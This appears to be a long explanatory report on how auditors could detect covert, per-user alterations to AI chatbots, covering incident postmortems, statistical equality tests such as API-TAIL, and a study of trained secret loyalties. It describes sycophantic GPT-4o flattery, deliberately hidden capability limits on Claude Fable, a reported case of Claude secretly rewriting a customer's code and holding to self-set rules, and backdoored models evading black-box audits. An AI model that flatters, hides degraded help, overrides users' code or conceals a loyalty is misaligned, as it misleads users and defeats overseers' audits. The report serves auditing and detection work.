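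$$P(C \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(D \mid C)\,P(C) + P(D \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.999} \approx 0.003$$

A difference is weak evidence here because it is only three times as likely with a covert change as without one (90% against 30%). Better detection would hardly help, since the probability of a covert change would still round to 0.3% even if every covert change produced a visible difference. Explaining the innocent differences helps far more. The last column of the table assumes that someone with the developer's list can rule out declared variants, leaving unexplained differences in only 0.5% of innocent pairs. A difference is then 180 times as likely with a covert change as without one, and the probability of a covert change rises to about 15%.

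Repeating the questions removes only the innocent differences that come from chance. If chance accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points, careful repetition leaves 10% of innocent pairs with a difference, and the probability of a covert change is still only 0.9%. The content of the difference also matters. If only 2% of innocent pairs differ in a way that repeatedly favours one politician, and covert changes made for that purpose still show 90% of the time, the probability of a covert change given such a difference is about 4%.

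Even if the probability that an unexplained difference is deliberate is 15%, roughly five out of six such differences have innocent causes, which might be faults, forgotten tests or a mistake in the list itself. That probability is a good reason to open an inquiry but a poor basis for an accusation.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, assumed here to be one in 1,000. Nobody knows the true figure for any real product. Ruling out declared variants gives a probability of about 0.2% if the starting figure is one in 100,000, and about 65% if it is one in 100. People who disagree about how honest a company is can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

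The example also assumes that nobody has placed the covert change inside a declared variant. An experiment might be listed as a test of shorter answers while its instructions also contain a line about a politician. An investigator who ruled out every difference that came from a listed experiment would rule out the covert change too. If half of the covert changes were in such variants, the 15% would fall to about 8%. The investigator therefore has to check each variant's contents against its description on the list.

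### Two slow investigations at Anthropic

To get from 0.3% to 15%, somebody has to explain almost every innocent difference. Two incidents at Anthropic suggest that this can take weeks, even for a developer with full access to its own systems and no reason to hide the answer.

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked when Anthropic confirmed part of the problem at the end of the month. The company's notice blamed an update to its inference stack, the software that runs a trained model, which had impaired one model for 56.5 hours. The full explanation was more complicated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped:

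1. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
2. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply.
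3. Also on 25 August, new code exposed a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The server sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this for the model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two others.

The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 16% of requests were misrouted and each person sent 20. If each request were misrouted independently, 97% of people would meet the problem at least once, and most would describe it in similar terms. If the routing were completely sticky, 16% of people would get 20 bad answers and the rest would get none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many more. The company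 received contradictory reports, and an accidental fault could look as though someone had selected particular users for worse service.

The fault could also have looked like a special version for certain customers. Developers can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through cloud companies. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who compared Anthropic's service with Google's at the end of August might have found a real difference in quality and suspected a commercial motive.

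Anthropic gives several reasons why its engineers were slow to find the causes. The company's routine tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effects of the compiler flaw changed with unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy controls that protect users from curious employees also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those users had not reported, which kept them from seeing the answers people were complaining about. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, but took two more weeks to deploy the fix everywhere.

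The second incident concerned Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes.

| In effect | Change | Who noticed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | People who kept the default | Faster but less capable answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to a session after an hour; a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | People who resumed idle sessions | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
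| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more | Users of three models | A 3% drop on one test of quality |

A programmer who chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while a colleague with other habits might have had trouble for weeks. Anthropic said the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". It explained only the first change inside the product. The company had tested the third change for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the 3% drop later, when engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

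Experiments made the second fault harder to find. Anthropic was running an internal test of how messages queue on its servers. It had also changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers trying to reproduce the complaint therefore often saw a working program, even in the version customers had. They took more than a week to confirm the cause.

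Outsiders made some progress on their own. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from reading the code first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later published, although Anthropic did not verify all her claims in its report.

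The audit could not show why Anthropic had made the changes, and people still disagreed about the reason after the company gave its explanation. Anthropic said that it deleted old reasoning to make resumed sessions faster and cheaper for users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company wanted to cut its own costs and that speed was a "convenient excuse". The same code would serve either purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to the complaints.

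Anthropic wrote both reports, and in both it denies degrading its models on purpose. They are good evidence that diagnosis is slow, since a company gains little by exaggerating how long it took to find its own mistakes. They contain no sign that anyone used the confusion as cover, and they do not show that a covert change would take as long to find. These faults made answers worse in erratic ways, whereas a change meant to benefit someone has to push answers in a consistent direction, which an investigator can look for. But everyone at Anthropic wanted these faults found, and an investigator looking for a covert change cannot count on that.

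### Would logs and colleagues give it away?

An A/B test would be a strange place to hide a covert change, because it creates evidence that colleagues would see. The platform logs who was in which arm, engineers review the code, and analysts read the results.

This objection is strongest against an employee who acts alone. Banerjee and Aarne describe such insiders as having legitimate access and knowing the system well, but only within the limits of their own permissions and expertise. These insiders also risk criminal prosecution. A state can combine stolen access with recruited staff and has few budget limits, so separating duties between colleagues protects less well against it.

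Reviewers can also miss what a change does. The code that repeatedly deleted Claude's reasoning passed several human and automated reviews, a series of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The reviewers had no reason to suspect bad faith, and the fault appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Automated review may be improving. When Anthropic later gave the code to Opus 4.7 with the related code it needed for context, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

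Logs are similarly limited, because they are most useful to someone who already suspects a particular change on a particular date. Anthropic knew what it had changed on 29 August 2025, and complaints rose sharply that day, but its engineers did not immediately connect the two. The company admits that it had no clear way to link user reports to its recent changes. Logs will not expose a covert arm if nobody compares them with complaints, though they may help to prove it existed once someone suspects it.

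Ferrara (2026), in the preprint *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, recalls that Volkswagen installed software that recognised when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and adjusted the engine to pollute less. The company's own engineers and records could have exposed the software earlier, but the official case began with outsiders. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and documented the discrepancy, and the US Environmental Protection Agency then took action. The discrepancy was evidence of a problem because the road and laboratory figures should have matched. AI auditors have a harder task, because two users' answers often should differ.

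### Would the test results give it away?

Analysts may miss an arm of an experiment that gives strange answers, even though they compare the arms on many measures. The best-documented reason to think so is OpenAI's release in April 2025 of a *sycophantic* update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the favourable results. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and the A/B tests did not measure it in enough detail.

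Press accounts based on New York Times reporting describe a clearer warning. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too sycophantic, and that managers approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts agree that a harmful version won its A/B test and that people who talked to it noticed something the measurements had missed, which is what matters for the objection.

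Testing each change separately would not necessarily have helped. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each looked beneficial on its own and that the combination may have caused the problem. In its earlier and simpler explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

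A covert change that made answers more flattering could therefore look like an improvement on the usual measures. A political slant might not affect those measures at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users approve of 80% of answers and that one message in 1,000 concerns a certain candidate. A slant that halves approval of those answers, to 40%, lowers the overall rate from 80% to 79.96%. An analyst would need about 16 million ratings in each arm to have a good chance of detecting so small a drop. With only ratings of answers about the candidate, the analyst would need about 20 in each arm, but would first have to think to examine that subject.

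Users quickly exposed GPT-4o's flattery once everyone had the update. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The flattery affected ordinary conversations, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users also noticed in September 2025 that ChatGPT sometimes switched them to a stricter model without saying so. The Czech report *OpenAI čelí kritice* (cdr.cz) describes how paying subscribers complained of a "hidden router" until OpenAI's Nick Turley explained that the system moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to protect vulnerable people. Users are therefore a safeguard against changes that many of them encounter often. They are a weaker safeguard when only one region or customer receives the changed version. In both the flattery and the routing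 cases, the public learned the reason for the change from OpenAI.

The GPT-4o episode also suggests an innocent explanation for answers that seem to serve the developer. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes a hypothetical company that constantly tests fine-tuned models and system prompts and releases only those that do well on its measures of user retention. After many rounds, the product could become good at keeping people subscribed even though nobody instructed it to. An investigator could reasonably object to such a bias, but would need more evidence to call it a covert change.

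After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. An update of 29 October 2026 is one example. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT to give shorter, less flattering answers to people who are on its free and cheapest plans or do not log in. Plus and Pro subscribers get the new model only after they reach their message limit. OpenAI published results showing that the new model made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six measures and scored 48.2 out of 100 on a set of health questions, down from 50.4.

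A free user and a Plus subscriber who compared medical advice that November would therefore have had a documented reason for some of the difference between their answers. The disclosure was incomplete, since OpenAI gave the error rates only in a graph, and Infobae cites a specialist site's complaint that the company published no comparative results on flattery. Even so, information like this lets an outsider begin to move from the second column of the invented table to the third.

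### Whether anyone has done it

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using an AI experiment or a regional version as cover for a covert change. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attempt would not be public and few outsiders are able to look for one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* notes that researchers can already train secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that these loyalties can evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. Such demonstrations do not show whether any company has served a model like this to its customers. The unauthorised edits to Grok's instructions that xAI acknowledged in 2025 did change a public product, but they did not use an experiment or regional version as cover.

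The closest case is a safeguard that Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the 319-page system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that it would deliberately limit Fable's usefulness for work on advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems used to train large models. The limits would "not be visible to the user", according to the original passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Fable would keep answering these requests instead of handing them to another model. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

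Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports Anthropic's statement that it would now visibly send affected requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API developers a reason for any refusal. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that it replaced the first version of the safeguard.

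Whether this was a covert change depends on what users were entitled to know. Anthropic had published the policy, its purpose and an estimate of its reach, so anyone could learn that it existed, and the case quickly became public. But an engineer who got a poor answer about a training system couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the reply. The affected customers had a reasonable claim to that information, and the company withheld it on purpose. Anthropic didn't use an experiment or regional version as cover, and the limits restricted a subject rather than favouring a politician or a product. Still, the case shows that a leading developer was willing to weaken answers invisibly for a selected group when it thought the reason was good.

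In another near case, in April 2025, Meta submitted a model called Llama-4 Maverick Experimental to LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The model briefly reached second place, but Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick. LMArena said Meta's reading of its rules had not matched what it expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its policy.

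Ferrara classes this as a *defeat device*, the legal term for software like Volkswagen's. His definition requires some way of telling a test from normal use, a concealed switch in behaviour, and a better result on the test than in normal use. The Maverick case meets the first and last conditions fairly clearly, since voters on the ranking got a version that the public did not. Concealment is more doubtful, because voters could see from the name that the model was experimental, though not how it differed from the public release. The likely benefit to Meta was a higher ranking, and nothing in the episode suggests that the model's answers favoured anybody.

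In November 2026, Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, said that Claude had secretly rewritten some of the company's code to ignore members' preferences about skin tone. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he published a code change and a test as evidence, but had not released logs to support his further claim that Claude had sabotaged another Keeper model. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that Claude can become too attached to rules it has set itself during long tasks, and that several models do this. If he is right, other customers should be able to find the same behaviour in their own projects, which would make a special version for Keeper an unlikely explanation.

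## Testing whether two users are served the same system

To find out whether two accounts get the same version of a chatbot, an investigator can send both accounts the same questions many times and compare the answers. Sampling and rounding make even a single version answer differently at different times, so the two sets of answers will never match exactly. The investigator instead tests whether both sets could have come from the same *distribution*, meaning the same probabilities over all possible answers. An investigator with a trusted copy of the model, called the *reference*, can also compare an account's answers with that copy's.

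The *false-alarm rate* of such a test is how often it reports a difference when both users get the same system, and its *power* is how often it detects a real difference of a given size. Neither figure is enough to judge a test by itself, because a test that never reports a difference has a false-alarm rate of zero but no power.

### Counting one kind of answer

Suppose an investigator suspects that one of two accounts gets answers that favour a certain company. She uses each account to ask 200 times which accounting software a small business should buy. She starts a new conversation each time and alternates between the accounts, so that an update halfway through affects both. The first account names the company in 24 answers (12%) and the second in 40 (20%).

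If both accounts got the same system, the best estimate of how often it names the company would be 64 times in 400, or 16%. The investigator divides the gap by the variation that chance would typically produce at that rate:

$$z = \frac{0.20 - 0.12}{\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.84 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 2.2$$

This corresponds to a *p-value* of about 0.03. If the accounts got the same system, about 3% of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, as this one is.

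The result is significant at the 0.05 level only if she tested a single question. If she tried 50 questions and reported the most striking result, it would mean very little, because the chance of at least one p-value this low would be more than three in four even if both accounts were served the same system. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of questions, from 0.05 to 0.001. The difference on the software question is then no longer significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 12% and 20% at the stricter threshold, she would need about 710 answers per account. With 200, the chance is about 14%. Collecting 710 answers per account for all 50 questions would take 71,000 requests.

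Working in two stages takes fewer requests, less than 21,000 in total. She could collect 200 answers per account for each question, pick the question with the largest gap, and test only that one on new answers. The threshold for the second stage is 0.05 again, and about 330 answers per account are enough for 80% power. She can't reuse the first answers in the second stage, because she picked the question for its large gap in those answers. She also risks picking the wrong question, because with 200 answers a chance gap on another question can exceed the real one.

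Counting the answers that name a company is easy, but to measure a slant in tone, somebody has to judge each answer, preferably without knowing which account it came from.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting requires the investigator to know what to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that compares whole answers without that knowledge. It starts from a *kernel*, a rule that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Theirs lines up the two answers and checks at how many positions they have the same token. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of answers from the two sources and *k* is the kernel, the distance between them is

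$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are, and the last measures how similar answers from different sources are. Suppose two answers from the same account match at 30% of positions on average, and two answers from different accounts match at 28%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.04. If both accounts got the same system, the distance would differ from zero only by chance.

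To judge whether 0.04 is larger than chance would produce, the investigator can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the distance. She repeats this about a thousand times. If four of a thousand shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.004.

The count of company names is a special case of this test. With a kernel that is 1 when both answers name the company and 0 otherwise, the distance is (0.20 − 0.12)² = 0.0064, the square of the gap in the first example. The choice of kernel therefore determines which differences the test looks for. Gao and colleagues point out that a narrow kernel can miss a difference entirely, while one that can detect every possible difference may need far more answers than is practical to collect.

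The researchers first tested the method on known alterations. They asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. Some versions of the models were *quantized*, with their weights stored in fewer digits to save memory, and others carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. The test also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This was true even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because training on one subject had slightly changed how the model wrote about others.

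In the summer of 2024, researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints (an *endpoint* is one provider's service for one model). The endpoints belonged to nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models, whose original weights anyone can download. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the original models. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. (Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.) Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

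These results describe services as they were in 2024. A failed test did not identify the cause. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed an optimisation that could change the answers. The others might have quantized the weights, made a software error or done something else. To avoid flagging a harmless choice, Gao and colleagues accepted both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of each model, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

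The method is weaker when only some answers are altered. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from their quantized versions. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. They also warn that honest providers' serving software can differ enough to cause false alarms. Classifiers trained to tell original from quantized text did no better, and were right about half the time. Asking a model what it is also fails, because a system prompt can dictate the reply.

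### Ranking an answer against a reference

An investigator who can run the claimed model herself can collect as many reference answers as she likes, so she needs fewer answers from the account. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model for each of 100 prompts.

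It gives each answer a score for how unexpected its words are. At every position, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used. The test then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 93 of them, its position *r* is 0.93. When the service runs the same model, every position is equally likely, so about ten of the 100 prompts should have values in each tenth of the range. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from that even spread:

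$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th smallest position. With four prompts, positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and give 0.02. Positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because all four answers are more unexpected than most of the reference answers.

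Zhu and colleagues varied the share of altered answers from none to all and averaged the statistical power over that range. The results depended heavily on the type of change.

| Change to the service | Average power of the rank test | Average power of the kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt that removes safety limits | 86–90% | 75–82% |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 39–64% | 21–63% |
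| Weights quantized to 8 bits | 5–13% | 4–16% |

The hidden prompts most resemble a covert change of these, and both tests usually caught them. But these prompts were meant to transform the model's behaviour, whereas a hidden line about one company might affect only one answer in a thousand. The testers also knew the exact settings of the honest service, which an outsider often doesn't.

A trivial difference in output can mislead a test. The kernel test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start, which shifted every later character by one position. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the same service in 19% of trials without the correction.

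### API-TAIL and the composite null

Both methods work best when there is one correct way to serve the model. Providers choose different temperatures, add default system prompts and penalize repeated words, and they seldom document these choices. A fair test therefore needs a *composite null*, the hypothesis that the answers came from one of many legitimate configurations. An investigator may reject it only if the answers are unusual under every one of those configurations.

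A composite null reduces a test's power, because a threshold high enough to allow for every temperature and penalty an honest provider might use may also allow a real substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, try to reduce this loss of power. They want to detect a provider that bills every request as the advertised model but sends some of them to a cheaper one. They argue that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that don't fit the rest.

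**Scoring each answer.** The investigator runs the claimed model on her own computer and measures how surprising it finds each token in the answer. The *surprisal* *s* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal *H* to expect at that position and its variance *σ*². For a model at temperature *T*, an answer's score is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

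If a model chooses each of an answer's 100 tokens from two candidates, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the answer typically contains about ten of the unlikely tokens, give or take three. An answer with 22 of them has a score of (22 − 10) / 3 = 4.

**Aligning the temperature.** The investigator then looks for the temperature that best explains the whole batch. She tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero:

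$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_r z_r(T)\right|$$

If all 200 answers in the example have about 22 unlikely tokens, the provider is probably just using a higher temperature. At a temperature of about 1.74, the model itself would produce 22 such tokens on average, so the scores fall to around zero and no answer looks odd. If only 20 of the 200 answers have 22 unlikely tokens and the rest have 10, the best-fitting temperature is about 1.06. That raises the expected number only to 11.2, so the 20 odd answers still score about 3.4.

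In the last step, the investigator counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, she generates answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates audits of each. For every configuration, she finds the count that honest audits exceed no more than 5% of the time, and she uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the study, the thresholds were between five and eight answers out of 200. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 0.3 of 200 honest answers would exceed 3, so the thresholds allow generously for real variation.

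When a provider substitutes 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the other model. Between 30% and 45% of those 20 have to score above 3 before the test flags the provider, unless some of the unsubstituted answers also score above 3.

### How well API-TAIL worked

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which many companies sell through the marketplace OpenRouter. They requested answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings, as an ordinary user would get. They collected 143,955 answers for about $30.

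They measured false alarms on 26 endpoints that they classed as ordinary and honest. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%, below the 10% limit they had set. They based the classification on the providers' descriptions and a short check that each endpoint applied the temperature setting. This is weaker evidence than inspecting the servers, so an endpoint could have been serving a substitute without their knowledge. The low false-alarm rates make that unlikely for substitutes the test can detect.

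One experiment measured the test's power by mixing real answers from cheaper models with answers generated from the claimed model, using 200 requests and 10% substitution.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
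| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three settings all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. More requests usually increase power. With 400 requests, the power to detect the version from another provider rose from 33% to 62% on short answers and from 69% to 93% in ordinary use.

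The exception is the version from the developer's own platform, which the test detected no more than 7% of the time in ordinary use, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. Both versions are nominally the same model, so the way the platform serves it presumably makes its text look typical of the newer release. An investigator whose test found no difference could not rule out this substitute, and she would not know beforehand which others the test would also miss.

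Under the same calibration, the two older methods had no power against 10% substitution in the main short-answer comparisons. This is consistent with their earlier results, which came from comparisons with one or two known configurations and often from services that replaced every answer. Mei and colleagues had also adapted both methods and were comparing them with their own. But a separate check, with sampling closer to the kernel test's original design, also gave zero power against two substitutes at rates of up to 25%. A version of API-TAIL without temperature alignment lost all power in three of the four combinations of model and request type, which supports Mei and colleagues' explanation that an uncorrected test has to tolerate too much.

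The list of legitimate configurations matters as much as the formula. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations with repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short answers, because the list was now too narrow.

### Covert changes that look legitimate

A list of differences to discount can also be too broad. Mei and colleagues look for cheap substitute models, and their method, API-TAIL, deliberately discounts differences that ordinary settings would explain. Someone who wants to favour a company could use one of those settings, such as a line in the system prompt. API-TAIL may therefore miss a covert change made this way, although the preprint does not draw this conclusion.

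Its results for system prompts suggest that this would sometimes happen. Although the list of legitimate configurations already included a default system prompt, one endpoint whose provider openly adds its own prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% in ordinary use. For another, which also used heavily quantized weights and ignored the temperature setting, the figures were 0.4% and 52.5%. The test therefore flags system prompts inconsistently, and a flag alone would not show whether a prompt was harmless or slanted.

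API-TAIL measures whether an answer's words are improbable under the claimed model, so it can miss a covert change that slants answers using probable words. "Her record on schools is strong" may be about as probable as "Her record on schools is mixed", so an account could get the first sentence far more often without any single answer scoring above 3. Counting favourable answers would detect this slant better, but only if the investigator thought to ask about the candidate.

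With the developer's help, an investigator can also shorten the list of configurations in the composite null. To test for a covert change, the list should contain only the variants that the developer had declared for that account on that day, which may be only two or three. It should not include a temperature or system prompt just because some other company might reasonably use it. A shorter list allows a lower threshold and leaves fewer innocent configurations that could explain the effect of an undeclared line in the system prompt. But if the declaration omits an ordinary setting, the test will flag an honest service, as the Qwen developer's endpoint illustrates.

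### Testing a model whose weights are secret

Both API-TAIL and the rank test score text with the claimed model's weights. Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so only the developer, or an auditor it gives access to, can run these tests on them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts their method to open models. Cai and colleagues note the same problem with another check, which compares the probabilities that some services report with those of a reference copy and is otherwise more sensitive than reading text. They see more promise in signed statements from the hardware about the software it runs, but the provider has to supply those.

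Outsiders are therefore left to compare one account with another. The kernel test suits this because it needs only the models' answers. Gao and colleagues used it to measure distances between 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI. Where the service reports token probabilities, outsiders can also compare those between accounts. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic's gave none.

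Comparing two accounts with each other reveals less than comparing them with a reference. If the developer has altered the model in the same way for both accounts, there is no difference to find. If the answers differ, the test cannot show which account has the altered version, or whether either has. Suppose the model names a company 12% of the time on one account and 20% on the other. The developer might have promoted the company on the second account or demoted it on the first, or the accounts might be in two arms of an ordinary experiment.

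The investigator also can't simulate honest configurations without the weights, but she can estimate how much honestly served accounts differ by comparing real accounts. Suppose she measures the distance for the suspicious pair and for 19 other pairs she has no reason to suspect. If all 20 pairs are alike in every relevant way, the suspicious pair has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest distance. Ordinary experiments and rounding affect the other pairs too, so the comparison allows for them without her having to list them. This method extends the idea behind the composite null, but these studies didn't test it, and it depends heavily on which accounts she chooses.

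### Looking for the loyalty itself

The tests so far check for any difference between two systems. An auditor can instead question one model directly to try to bring out a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how well this works on models they had altered themselves. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme, harmful acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help him. In other conversations the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

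The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those where the condition was absent, and at most 1% of those where the politician was someone else.

The auditors used two approaches. In the first, they gave the models fixed prompts based on five techniques, such as asking a model about its loyalties or starting a confession for it to finish, and collected 30 answers from each model for each technique. In the second, an automated auditor called Petri held 20 conversations with each model. Lamerton and Roger repeated both approaches with five levels of knowledge.

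| What the auditor knew | Fixed prompts that exposed the loyalty | Automated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Altered and original models looked alike |
| 2. They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Looked alike |
| 3. As level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | Looked alike |
| 4. As level 2, plus the politician it favours | 0–17%, depending on model and technique | Looked largely alike |
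| 5. Both the condition and the politician | 18% for the middle-sized model | Loyal behaviour in 40–70% of conversations, but also in 70% for one unaltered model |

The zeros come from 1,800 answers across four altered models, including an extra version of the middle-sized one. Knowing whom the models were loyal to helped more than knowing when the loyalty appeared, at least with fixed prompts. Even at the fourth level, the best result was about five successes in 30 attempts.

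The last row shows why an auditor needs a comparison. The smallest unaltered model helped extreme users so readily that it looked loyal in 70% of conversations, while its altered version looked loyal in 40%. An auditor who read only the transcripts could therefore have accused the wrong model.

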